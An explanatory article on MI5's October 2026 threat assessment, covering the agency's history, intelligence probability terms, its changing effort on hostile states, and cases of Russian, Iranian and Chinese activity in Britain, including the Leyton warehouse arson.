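# MI5's October 2026 assessment of a "more contested era" and rising state threats

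## MI5, state threats and the speech of 13 October 2026

MI5, officially the Security Service, is the United Kingdom's domestic security agency and deals chiefly with terrorism and the hostile activity of foreign states. On 13 October 2026 its Director General, Sir Ken McCallum, said in a speech at the agency's London headquarters that a "more contested era" had replaced the stability of the post-Cold War years. He named Russia, Iran and China as the states that worried MI5 most, described how artificial intelligence (AI) adds to the danger, and asked the public to help the country withstand it. Newspapers and broadcasters in many countries reported the speech, and some changed its meaning. Judging the claims requires knowing what MI5's terms mean and how little of its evidence outsiders see.

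### What MI5 does

The agency dates from October 1909, when Captain Vernon Kell of the army and Captain Mansfield Cumming of the Royal Navy set up a Secret Service Bureau to deal with German espionage. Kell's half of the bureau, which handled counter-espionage within the British Isles, became MI5, and Cumming's, which gathered intelligence overseas, became MI6. The name MI5 dates from the First World War, when the agency was the fifth branch of the Directorate of Military Intelligence. It is now a civilian body, and Parliament first set out its functions in the Security Service Act 1989. More than 5,000 people work there, according to MI5's *About Us*, and the agency publicly identifies only the Director General.

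MI6, also called the Secret Intelligence Service, collects intelligence abroad to support the government's foreign, defence, security and economic policy. GCHQ, the third agency, collects intelligence by intercepting communications, and also houses the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend their networks. Both come under the Foreign Secretary, while MI5 comes under the Home Secretary. MI5 is only roughly a "domestic" agency, because plots against Britain often start in other countries and it has staff around the world.

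MI5 officers cannot arrest or detain anyone. They investigate using surveillance and secret informants (whom MI5 calls agents), and they work with the police when they find that someone is preparing a crime. The police make the arrest, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a court decides guilt. Most types of MI5 intelligence can serve as evidence in a criminal trial, although the law allows the authorities to withhold sensitive details. MI5's *Resources and Links* lists the 43 police forces of England and Wales and the national forces of Scotland and Northern Ireland among its partners. Ministers cannot tell MI5 whom to investigate, and MI5 does not make government policy.

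### The terms

State threats are hostile acts by or for a foreign government that fall short of open war, including spying, sabotage, cyber-attack, political interference and violence against individuals. The term covers more than the theft of military secrets. In May 2026, for example, a jury convicted Bill Yuen and Peter Wai of helping a foreign intelligence service, in this case Hong Kong's police. Security Minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in *National security developments and the national threat level* that the pair had surveilled and intimidated dissidents on behalf of China.

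Hybrid warfare is a narrower term than state threats. It describes a state's combined use of sabotage, cyber-attack, disinformation and similar methods, at a level too low to bring a military response. A lone spy copying documents would be a state threat but not hybrid warfare. McCallum applied the term to Russia. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports two of his examples: a cyber-attack on Polish energy infrastructure, and an attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with a drone carrying explosives. Poland and Germany belong to NATO, the Western military alliance whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. According to McCallum, Russia keeps each act below the level that would bring the alliance in directly.

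A proxy is a person or group, often criminal, that acts for a state without being its officer. McCallum again used Russia as his example. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) summarises his argument that Moscow relies on volunteers and paid criminals because Western governments have expelled about 1,000 Russian officials from embassies since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. McCallum said Iran also uses criminals, targeting its opponents, Iranian media organisations and Israeli interests in Britain.

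Proxies cost less than trained officers and are easier to disown, which makes it harder to attribute an act, that is, to judge with a stated degree of confidence that a particular state was behind it. In autumn 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) had "almost certainly" directed a suspected plot against RAF Fairford, an English airbase that American forces use. Senior Iranian officials denied it. At the time of McCallum's speech the police had arrested several men over the plot and released them on bail, so the government had blamed a foreign state before any court had heard the evidence.

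Officials also make looser statements that are easy to mistake for attributions. For example, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, reports that the centre managed more than 200 cyber incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. The centre believed that about 75 per cent of them had links to state actors. This is an estimate for the whole group and does not attribute any single incident to Russia, China or Iran.

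Caseload is the investigative work that MI5 has open, so it measures the agency's activity and can change separately from the number of hostile acts. If a gang paid by a foreign government sets fire to a warehouse, and MI5 opens separate inquiries into the arsonist, his recruiter and the middleman abroad, the caseload rises by three and the number of fires by one. Extra investigators or more tip-offs from the public could also raise the caseload with no change in what hostile states are doing. McCallum said that the state-threat caseload had quadrupled in a decade. The summary accompanying *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) changes this to a fourfold increase in threats.

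### A public speech by a secret agency

Public speeches of this kind are fairly new for MI5. Andrew Parker, McCallum's predecessor, gave the first on-camera speech by a Director General in October 2017, according to MI5's *Director General Andrew Parker* (2017). Under McCallum, the agency has adopted the label "annual threat update", which appears in the title of MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), published that July. McCallum gave the 2022 speech in November to an invited audience. The format has stayed much the same. The Director General surveys the dangers from terrorists and foreign states, describes some cases and explains what MI5 and its partners are doing.

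The 1989 Act also requires the Director General to report every year to the Prime Minister and the Home Secretary, but MI5 keeps that report secret. MI5 also follows a rule known as "neither confirm nor deny", under which it will not comment on its operations even when a claim about them is false. The reasoning is that if MI5 denied one false story, people would take its silence about the next one as confirmation.

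The public therefore hears the Director General's conclusions and a few chosen examples, but cannot inspect the case files or the method of counting. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner have closer access, and both oversee MI5 and publish their own reports. Anyone else who wants to check a figure from the speech usually has to look for traces of it in court records, police statements or the findings of other governments. MI5 knows things about hostile states that nobody else in Britain knows, which is a good reason to take its chief seriously. But it also depends on public money, and even an honest agency in that position could find it easier to notice growth in its own work than a decline. Jarvis told Parliament in May 2026 that the government had given the intelligence services nearly £600 million more the year before.

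In the October 2026 speech McCallum said that Britain had entered a new era of national security, which was not a "temporary blip". State threats and terrorism now each took up roughly half of MI5's operational work, and the state-threat caseload had quadrupled in ten years. Russia was "aggressor number one", though it was short of spies and had resorted to hiring criminals. Iran had widened its campaign over the past year and begun to show interest in harder targets such as military sites. Police had made more than 50 arrests over Iran-linked operations, many of which targeted Jewish communities. China was spying in Britain, and MI5 had sent universities an alert about it two weeks earlier. AI was already speeding up the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and McCallum's gravest worry was that terrorists might one day use it to develop biological weapons. A new AI Threat Assessment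 Centre (AITAC) would study such dangers. Terrorism remained a top concern, and Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reports that the year's most marked trend was a rise in cases where extreme anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim grievance was turning into terrorist intent. McCallum thought Britain should respond to these threats by building resilience, meaning the ability to withstand hostile acts and recover from them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) notes that McCallum spoke of resilience in systems, society and technology, and wanted a "team of teams" drawn from well beyond government to build it.

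The items in that summary have been independently checked to very different degrees. Only MI5 can count its caseload, so the fourfold increase, which made many of the headlines, is among the least tested evidence in the speech. The police can confirm an arrest, but an arrest requires only reasonable suspicion, and many arrests lead to no charge. A charge means that prosecutors thought the evidence strong enough to put before a court. McCallum mentioned one from September 2026, against a man accused of preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon, in south-west England. A conviction means that a jury heard both sides and was sure, so the verdicts against Yuen and Wai, which McCallum also cited, are the best-tested evidence in the speech. Russia and Iran both deny carrying out hostile acts in Britain.

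### What "almost certainly" means

Burnham's "almost certainly" has a fixed meaning in British intelligence work. Analysts across the government use a shared scale, the Probability Yardstick, which ties each of seven verbal terms to a range of probability. A small team in the Joint Intelligence Organisation, under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, maintains the scale. The approximate ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

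| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | more than 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because few of their judgements come from numerical data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would suggest false precision. Each word has a fixed range so that the reader understands it as the writer meant it. Under the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards*, analysts should explain any other expression of probability they use. In 2022, Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, began publicly posting regular assessments of the war in Ukraine that use the same vocabulary.

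Some of the terms can mislead a reader who does not know the ranges. Analysts use "realistic possibility" for something they think probably will not happen or probably did not happen. A "highly unlikely" event may have a one-in-five chance. The ranges have gaps between them, and no term covers even odds.

Analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low. This is separate from the probability that the judgement is true. Confidence reflects how sound and stable the basis for that probability estimate is, given the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complicated or fast-moving the subject is. For example, if one well-placed source says that a foreign service ordered an arson attack, analysts might call the state's involvement highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement, because a single contrary report could overturn it. If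 ten independent sources said the same, the probability might hardly change, but confidence would rise a good deal.

If Burnham was repeating the analysts' own term, they put the chance that the IRGC directed the Fairford plot at 95 per cent or more. But the standards apply to analysts, and a prime minister speaking in public may use the same words more freely. The phrase also does not indicate how much evidence supported the judgement, as a confidence rating would.

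### "Highly likely" and the terrorism threat level

McCallum also said that a terrorist attack was "highly likely", a phrase from another official scale, the national terrorism threat level. *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), from the police's counter-terrorism advice service ProtectUK, lists the five levels as low (an attack is highly unlikely), moderate (possible but not likely), substantial (likely), severe (highly likely) and critical (highly likely in the near future). The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the level independently of ministers, based on the available intelligence and terrorists' capabilities, intentions and likely timing. It raised the level from substantial to severe on 30 April 2026, the day after a stabbing attack on Jewish people in Golders Green, north London. The UK government's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) explains that "severe"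 means an attack is highly likely within the next six months.

The published definitions of the threat levels give no percentages, so they don't support reading "severe" as the yardstick's 80 to 90 per cent. The two scales also have different categories. "Possible, but not likely" does not appear on the yardstick, and "critical" and "severe" use the same words for how probable an attack is but differ in how soon it may come. An analyst can apply the yardstick to any statement, including one about the past, such as who ordered a fire last March. The threat level is a single forecast, for the whole country, of whether a terrorist attack is coming.

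That forecast does not cover state threats. When the level went up in April, the government said the main cause was the growing danger from Islamist and extreme right-wing terrorists based in Britain, and described a rise in state-linked physical threats as part of the background. Two weeks later, Jarvis told Parliament that the system covered only terrorism and that a review of it had begun. Britain therefore had no public measure of state threats in May 2026 comparable to the one for terrorism.

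## 1989 to 2017: work on hostile states shrinks and terrorism takes over

Since 1993, MI5 and the parliamentary committee that oversees it have published, with gaps, the share of MI5's work that goes to each kind of threat. These figures are the closest thing Britain has to a long public record of official concern about hostile states. Like the caseload, they measure MI5's own activity.

### From Soviet spies to the IRA

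In July 1993, when MI5 published a booklet about itself, about 70 per cent of its work was against terrorism, most of it Irish. Another 5 per cent was against subversion, meaning attempts to undermine parliamentary democracy from within. The remaining 25 per cent covered counter-espionage and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A source told The Independent that counter-espionage had been twice as large before 1991. MI5's *Intelligence Security and the Law* similarly reports that resources for counter-espionage halved in the four years to 1994, while the share of effort going to counter-terrorism doubled.

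Judging by those figures, MI5 probably gave about 35 per cent of its effort to terrorism in 1990 and 40 to 50 per cent to hostile states. The hostile-state share was at most 50 per cent, because some of the 25 per cent in 1993 was work on weapons.

The Soviet bloc collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union in 1991. In *Since the Cold War*, the historian Christopher Andrew quotes MI5 as reporting to the Home Secretary that the espionage threat from some countries had "all but disappeared" over those years. MI5 made an exception for Russia. Much of the decline came from Eastern Europe, where intelligence services that had spied on Britain alongside the Soviet KGB now answered to governments that wanted good relations with the West.

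Ministers already wanted to use the spare staff against the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland and bombing English cities. In October 1992 MI5 took over from the police the lead role in gathering intelligence on the IRA in Britain. Statewatch's *Military Intelligence & NI* quotes the Home Secretary telling the Commons that the end of the Cold War gave an "opportunity to switch more resource" to that work. Later in the decade the IRA called ceasefires, and some politicians began to question MI5's purpose. Times Higher Education reported in the late 1990s that MI5's staff had dropped from 2,000 to 1,800. Chris Mullin, who chaired the Commons home affairs committee, thought the intelligence agencies had "run out of things to do".

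### Counter-terrorism after 2001

Al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and ended any talk of shrinking MI5. On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's trains and a bus. In 2006/07 MI5 spent 92 per cent of its effort on counter-terrorism, leaving 8 per cent for everything else. MI5 later told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that its staff had often said at the time, "we haven't yet found the edges of this problem".

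Most of the figures below come from the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Russia* (2020). The 1990 figure is the estimate above, the 1993 figure comes from the booklet, and the 2018/19 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *What we just learned about British intelligence*. The last row is based on McCallum's statement in October 2026 that MI5's terrorism and state-threat work were about equal in scale.

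| Year | Share of MI5's effort on hostile states |
|---|---|
| 1990 | perhaps 40% to 50% |
| 1993 | under 25% |
| Late 1990s | about 20% |
| 2001/02 | 16% |
| 2003/04 | 10.7% |
| 2008/09 | 3% |
| 2013/14 | 14.5% |
| 2018/19 | 13% |
| 2026 | roughly half |

MI5's growth was too small to offset the fall to 3 per cent, although the committee pointed out that a falling share need not mean fewer people when the service is growing. Twenty per cent of a staff of 1,800 is 360 people. Even if MI5 had doubled in size by 2008/09, 3 per cent would have been only about 110 people to cover Russia, China, Iran and every other hostile state.

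GCHQ's work on hostile states declined similarly. At the height of the Cold War, it put 70 per cent of its effort into the Soviet bloc. That share fell to 16 per cent by 2000 and 4 per cent by 2006, and a large increase did not begin until 2016.

### The killing of Alexander Litvinenko

Russia's best-known hostile act in Britain during these years came when MI5's work on hostile states was near its low point. Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, had fled to Britain and become a fierce critic of President Vladimir Putin. On 1 November 2006 he met two Russians, Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitry Kovtun, in a London hotel and drank tea containing polonium-210, a rare radioactive substance. He died three weeks later. In May 2007 British prosecutors announced that they would charge Lugovoi with murder. Russia refused to extradite him, and Britain expelled four Russian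 diplomats.

An official finding on who was behind the killing took more than nine years. The coroner could not consider secret intelligence at an inquest, and in 2013 ministers refused to set up a public inquiry, which could have heard it in private. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, acknowledged that international relations had been a factor. Litvinenko's widow, Marina, challenged the refusal in the High Court and won. The government announced an inquiry in July 2014, days after a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine.

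Sir Robert Owen, the judge who led the inquiry, reported in January 2016 that he was sure Lugovoi and Kovtun had poisoned Litvinenko. He thought it strongly probable that the FSB had directed them, and he concluded that Putin had probably approved the operation. Russia denied any involvement. As is common in attribution, Owen was less certain about who gave the orders than about who carried them out. The poisoners had left a radioactive trail across London, but the evidence about who gave the orders was largely circumstantial or secret.

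The Intelligence and Security Committee later said the murder showed that Russia had gone from potential partner to "established threat". The share of MI5's effort spent on hostile states kept falling for at least two more years, so its division of effort gives no sign that anyone acted on such a conclusion at the time. The United States still attempted a "reset" with Russia in 2009, and the British Prime Minister went to Moscow in 2011 hoping to rebuild relations. The committee saw "a stark comparison" between the steps taken after Litvinenko's death and the response to the Salisbury poisoning of 2018 (The Moscow Times, 2020).

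### Did the government neglect Russia?

The committee's main criticism, published in July 2020, was that the government had for years "badly underestimated" both the danger from Russia and the response it required. The committee had already warned in its 2001–02 annual report that moving resources to counter-terrorism was opening gaps in intelligence elsewhere. The government replied that it was confident nobody had taken, or would take, an unacceptable risk with national security. A year later the committee thought the gaps had grown, and in 2003–04 it said that MI5 was "inevitably" taking significant risks in counter-espionage.

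The heads of the agencies rejected the suggestion that they had neglected Russia. MI5 said that terrorism had left it no choice. GCHQ said it had kept the capabilities against Russia that would be hardest to replace, and had built on them again after Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. MI6 said the appetite for work on Russia had "waxed and waned", which seems to describe the problem more than defend against the criticism. Outside commentators had some sympathy with the agencies. The defence think tank RUSI's *The ISC's Russia Report Offers More Critiques of the Intelligence Community* calls the committee's question "loaded", and an intelligence expert writing in The Conversation argued that the criticism should be weighed against the growing list of other threats.

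MI5's defence is convincing for the years just after 2005. With an unknown number of bomb plots under way, few people would have wanted it to move investigators on to Russian embassy staff, and the committee accepted that terrorism had to come first. The defence is weaker for 2001 to 2004, when the committee was already pointing out the harm to work on hostile states. It also does little to excuse ministers, who could have paid for more work on both terrorism and hostile states. The committee criticised the policy departments more than the "busy Agencies". It thought successive governments had welcomed Russian money into Britain without enough thought for security, and found this harder to forgive.

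In late 2024, The Independent quoted McCallum describing the same kind of trade-off, with "uncomfortable choices" between dealing with tomorrow morning's threat and preparing for what the country would need in five years. During the 2000s, MI5 nearly always put the immediate threat first.

The committee said that the recent growth in work on Russia was not due only, or perhaps at all, to a continuing escalation of the threat, and looked like "playing catch-up". This matters for judging the 2026 speech because some of any later rise, including the quadrupled caseload, could reflect how little MI5 had been looking when it devoted 3 per cent of its effort to hostile states.

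### How stable were the post-Cold War years?

CNN's report of the October 2026 speech puts "more contested era" in quotation marks but not "stability", so "stability" may be a journalist's summary of what McCallum said. It would be a poor description of what MI5 was dealing with. The IRA bombed the City of London in 1993 and the centre of Manchester in 1996. Terrorist attacks followed in 2001, 2005 and 2017, and those in 2017 killed 36 people in London and Manchester. British forces also fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. McCallum himself said in October 2024 that his first twenty years at MI5 had been "crammed full of terrorist threats", according to Jersey Evening Post's *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat*.

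The word makes more sense if it refers only to relations between powerful states. McCallum made that distinction in 2024 when he spoke of a 20- to 30-year "holiday" from serious conflict between major states. Britain did have such a holiday, since for most of the 1990s and 2000s no major power seemed likely to attack it or its allies, and Western governments hoped to make Russia a partner.

The holiday's end is harder to date, but counting 20 to 30 years from the Soviet collapse puts it between 2011 and 2021. Litvinenko died and Russia invaded Georgia, in 2008, before that period began. Russia took Crimea during it, in 2014, and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine just after it, in 2022. The committee thought Western hopes of partnership had clearly failed by the mid-2000s. On that view, the contested era began some time before MI5 had the staff to deal with it, and the later change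 was partly in Britain's awareness of the threat.

### More resource than in the Cold War

In the same speech McCallum said that MI5 now puts "more resource" into work against hostile states than it did in the Cold War. He was comparing the people and money MI5 commits to this work, whereas CNN introduced the remark with the much larger claim that the threat from states had grown to eclipse the Cold War era.

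MI5 has not published the numbers behind the comparison. The table gives a rough check by multiplying MI5's total staff by the share of effort given to each type of work. It assumes that MI5 was about as large in 1990 as in 1993, when it had around 2,000 staff.

| Year | Total staff | Share on hostile states | Equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 2,000 | up to 50% | up to 1,000 |
| 1993 | about 2,000 | under 25% | under 500 |
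| 2018/19 | about 4,400 | 13% | about 570 |
| 2026 | more than 5,000 | roughly half | about 2,500 |

Between 1993 and 2018/19, the share of MI5's effort spent on hostile states probably fell a good deal, but the equivalent number of staff rose because MI5 more than doubled in size.

The last column is only a rough guide, because the percentages describe operational work and many of MI5's employees do something else. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that just under 340 people belonged to the group that carried out surveillance, phone taps and the interception of mail. The categories have also changed. State threats now include cyber-attacks and the intimidation of exiles. During the Cold War, MI5 counted subversion separately, although some of the people it watched for subversion had links to Moscow.

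Still, McCallum's claim would hold even if all 2,000 or so of MI5's staff in 1990 had been working against hostile states, because the 2026 figure is higher. The claim would be wrong only if MI5 had more than 2,500 people on such work during the Cold War, and there is no sign that it had anything like that number.

But the claim is less striking than it sounds, because MI5 made a similar one more than a decade earlier. It told the Intelligence and Security Committee that in 2013/14, when hostile states took only 14.5 per cent of its effort, slightly more staff were working on Russia than during the Cold War. This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 briefing. Even if MI5 had 4,400 staff in 2013/14, which is probably too high, 14.5 per cent would be about 640 people for all hostile states, and counter-espionage may well have employed more than that before 1991. Perhaps MI5 was comparing work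 on Russia with work on the Soviet Union alone, leaving out the East German, Czechoslovak and other allied services that had also occupied many of its officers, but nobody outside MI5 can check this without the underlying figures.

A comparison of MI5's resources also does not show that hostile states are more dangerous to Britain now than in the Cold War, because the greatest danger then was a Soviet nuclear attack or an invasion of Western Europe, which the armed forces and NATO were mainly responsible for deterring. The share of effort is a better guide to how MI5's priorities have changed, since it does not depend on the agency's size. Hostile states have gone from 3 per cent of MI5's work to about half in less than twenty years, roughly the same share as in 1990.

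## 2018 to 2025: poisonings, expelled spies, hired criminals and new laws

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury, in southern England. Skripal, a former colonel in Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had spied for MI6 and come to Britain in a prisoner exchange. British investigators concluded that GRU officers had put Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on his front door handle. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to Russia, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. Russia denied any involvement.

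The government reacted much faster than it had to the killing of Litvinenko, when it took eight months to expel four Russian diplomats. Eight days after the attack, Theresa May, by then Prime Minister, told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible, and two days later Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats. More than twenty allied countries also expelled Russian officials, over 100 between them.

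McCallum later called this response a template. In his November 2022 speech (MI5, *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, 2022), he said that expelling spies had to be combined with stopping Russia from replacing them. Since Salisbury, Britain had refused more than 100 Russian applications for diplomatic visas on national security grounds.

European governments followed the template on a larger scale after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By that November they had expelled more than 600 Russian officials, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. McCallum thought no other recent event in Europe had done the Russian intelligence services as much strategic damage. In October 2026 he put the number expelled since the invasion at about 1,000. That figure covers Western countries generally, not only Europe, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier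 one, and both include officials who were not spies. If two-thirds of the 1,000 were spies, as MI5 believed of the first 600, Russia lost nearly 700 intelligence officers.

### How the proxy model works

An intelligence officer at an embassy has years of training and a cover job. He also has diplomatic immunity, so the host country can usually only expel him. He can meet an informant in person, judge whether the man is reliable and teach him how to avoid surveillance. A service that has lost such officers must find people who already live in the target country, or can easily enter it, and manage them remotely.

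In his October 2025 speech, reprinted in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), McCallum said that Russia's services recruit people on social media, instruct them through encrypted apps and offer to pay them in cryptocurrency. An advertisement on a messaging app costs almost nothing, and the recruiter can stay in Russia. Criminals are obvious recruits because they are used to breaking the law for money and know others who will do the same. The handler can begin with a small task, such as filming a building, to test whether the recruit follows instructions.

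Recruits often hire other people, who may not know who ordered the attack. If the police catch only the arsonist, he may be unable to name a Russian officer, and Russia can dismiss the attack as ordinary crime. To attribute it to a state, investigators have to recover messages or trace payments from further up the chain.

This is often possible because amateurs make mistakes. They use their own cars and phones, film themselves and boast to friends. They also have little reason to stay loyal. McCallum warned would-be proxies that their handlers might never pay them and that they would not be included in a prisoner exchange.

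The loss of trained officers only partly explains the use of proxies. In May 2025 six Bulgarians received prison sentences totalling about fifty years for spying for Russia in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Their group began work in 2020, two years before the mass expulsions. Its leader, Orlin Roussev, ran it from a seaside guesthouse in Norfolk full of surveillance equipment. Iran also hires criminals, though it has not lost hundreds of embassy staff. Proxies are cheap and deniable, so a state might well want them even if all its officers were still in place.

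### The Leyton warehouse fire

The best-documented British example of the proxy model is an arson attack in Leyton, east London, in March 2024. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb described it at length in her sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025).

Dylan Earl was 20, lived with his parents in Leicestershire, worked for his father and dealt cocaine. In June 2023 he joined a channel on the messaging app Telegram that supported the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Russia's leaders took direct control of Wagner after it mutinied that month, and its new jobs included finding people in Europe to act for Russia. Britain banned it as a terrorist organisation in September. A channel representing Wagner, with more than 500,000 subscribers, published at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 inviting Europeans to join the fight against Ukraine's supporters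 by contacting a user called Privet Bot. Earl was soon in touch with Privet Bot and a second account, Lucky Strike, and accepted their offer of money for "missions".

The target in Leyton was a pair of warehouse units whose occupants sent humanitarian aid, Starlink satellite equipment and other goods to Ukraine. Earl never went there, and offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London who worked at Gatwick airport and wanted money for ketamine. Reeves recruited his friend Nii Mensah, and Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena, who was effectively homeless, found a driver through his mother.

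Late on 20 March the four men drove to the industrial estate, buying petrol on the way. Rose poured it around the outside of the warehouse and lit it while Mensah streamed the scene live to Earl. A lorry driver who had been in his cab nearby tried to put the fire out. Sixty firefighters tackled it, and residents of flats five metres from the warehouse had to leave, but nobody was hurt. The judge put the total damage at about £1.3 million, while the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* gives around £1 million.

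The men made very little from the attack. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, and Reeves said he himself was to get £8,000. But Earl's contacts thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay in full. Earl told a psychiatrist he had received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency. According to LBC, the court heard that the attackers never got the money they had hoped for.

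Earl's contacts then directed him to Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman in London who had criticised President Putin and the war. Earl and Reeves discussed kidnapping him and attacking his restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair, which had 34 flats above them. Earl had someone film the premises and agreed a price of £25,000 with Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from him. He warned that Evans would get no more than a quarter of the fee if the building did not burn down completely. Privet Bot now wanted to approve the time and place in advance. The police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the Leyton fire, before anyone had carried out the plan.

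The men were sentenced in October 2025. The table gives each man's age in March 2024 and leaves out time under supervision after release.

| Defendant | Role | Main convictions | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, 20 | Took orders from the Wagner accounts and arranged the fire | Aggravated arson; preparing acts for a foreign power; cocaine dealing (guilty pleas) | 17 years |
| Jake Reeves, 22 | Recruited Mensah | Aggravated arson; agreeing to accept money from a foreign intelligence service (guilty pleas) | 12 years |
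| Nii Mensah, 21 | Recruited Rose and Asmena; filmed the fire | Aggravated arson (jury verdict) | 9 years |
| Jakeem Rose, 21 | Lit the fire | Aggravated arson (jury verdict); carrying a knife (guilty plea) | 8 years, plus 10 months for the knife |
| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | Found the driver; waited in the car | Aggravated arson (jury verdict) | 7 years |
| Ashton Evans, 19 | Knew of the fire; discussed the Mayfair plan | Failing to disclose information about terrorist acts (jury verdict); cocaine dealing (guilty plea) | 9 years |

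The jury acquitted the driver and another man whom prosecutors had accused of failing to disclose what he knew.

Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023 of activity linked to a foreign state. Mensah, Rose and Asmena, who carried out the attack, were not convicted under the Act. For many of its offences, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that he was acting for a foreign power. Prosecutors accepted that neither these three men nor Reeves had known this at the time of the fire. Reeves was convicted under the Act for continuing to plan with Earl after he found out.

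The judge still ruled that the arson had a "terrorist connection" in all five men's cases, because under sentencing law an attack can have one even if the attacker does not know its purpose. She treated this as a moderate aggravating factor for the three who carried out the arson. Hiding the customer's identity from the people who carry out an attack therefore limits the charges they face, but they can still receive long sentences.

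The men were careless and left the police plenty of evidence. Street cameras recorded their car, which was registered to the driver, and Rose dropped a large knife that had his DNA on it. Investigators also recovered Mensah's video. But this evidence helped only after the warehouse had burned. If Earl's figure is right, the Russian side paid 5,000 euros for a fire that caused at least £1 million in damage. A handler who can buy attacks at that price, and who loses nothing when his recruits go to prison, can tolerate many failures.

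The evidence that Russia was responsible is strong, though no Russian has stood trial. Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty, the messages survived, and the judge found that Wagner had commissioned the attack. The jury could convict Mensah, Rose and Asmena of arson without deciding who had ordered the fire.

### Iran-linked plots up to 2025

Iran's main aim in Britain has been to silence its opponents. Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in London, has been a frequent target. In December 2023 a jury convicted a man of scouting its headquarters for terrorists, and in March 2024 attackers stabbed one of its presenters, Pouria Zeraati, outside his London home.

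McCallum has given several counts of Iranian plots. They cover different periods and use different wording.

| Speech | Number | Period | What McCallum counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | At least 10 | January to November 2022 | Potential threats to kidnap or kill British or UK-based people whom Iran saw as enemies |
| October 2024 | 20 | January 2022 to October 2024 | Iran-backed plots, posing potentially lethal threats, to which MI5 and the police had responded |
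| October 2025 | More than 20 | October 2024 to October 2025 | Potentially lethal Iran-backed plots that MI5 had "tracked" |

The three counts may not measure the same thing. MI5 may "track" a plot that is still only an idea, while one that it and the police "responded to" may have been further along, and the 2022 figure could include threats that never became plots. If the counts are comparable, MI5 found about one plot a month in 2022, fewer than one every two months from then until October 2024, and nearly two a month over the following year, which would be a sharp rise. MI5 has not published a list, so outsiders cannot tell whether it counted several approaches to hired criminals about the same victim once or several times. None of the figures counts completed attacks, arrests or convictions.

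Jewish and Israeli people were also at risk. Jarvis told Parliament in March 2025 that Iran's intelligence services had a long record of targeting them around the world. The clearest example before 2026 came from Australia, whose government said in August 2025 that Iran had directed arson attacks on a kosher restaurant in Sydney and a synagogue in Melbourne. McCallum mentioned these attacks in his October speech, along with failed assassination attempts in the Netherlands and Spain. Britain and thirteen other countries had jointly condemned Iranian efforts to kill, kidnap and harass people in Europe and North America. Several governments with their own investigators had reached similar conclusions, which makes MI5's general account of Iran more credible but does not confirm the British totals.

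### MI5's public alerts about China

The Chinese activity McCallum has described is less violent and more patient. In 2022 he described Chinese officials cultivating people early in their careers and building a "debt of obligation" over many years. By 2025 his examples included hacking, attempts to lure British academics into handing over technology, and Hong Kong police bounties on more than a dozen pro-democracy activists living in Britain.

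Much of this is hard to prosecute, and some of it was not a crime before 2023. MI5 has therefore sometimes warned possible targets about a named person. In January 2022 it sent Parliament an alert about Christine Lee, a London solicitor. MI5 said she had knowingly engaged in political interference for the United Front Work Department, the part of the Chinese Communist Party that builds influence abroad. Lee denied it and took MI5 to the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, but lost in 2024. In November 2025 MI5 sent another alert, warning MPs and peers about two online recruiters who it said were approaching people in Parliament for China's Ministry of State Security. China rejected the accusation.

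MI5 can issue an alert quickly and without revealing its sources, but in doing so it publicly accuses someone without a trial. The best-known prosecution for alleged Chinese spying in Parliament never reached trial.

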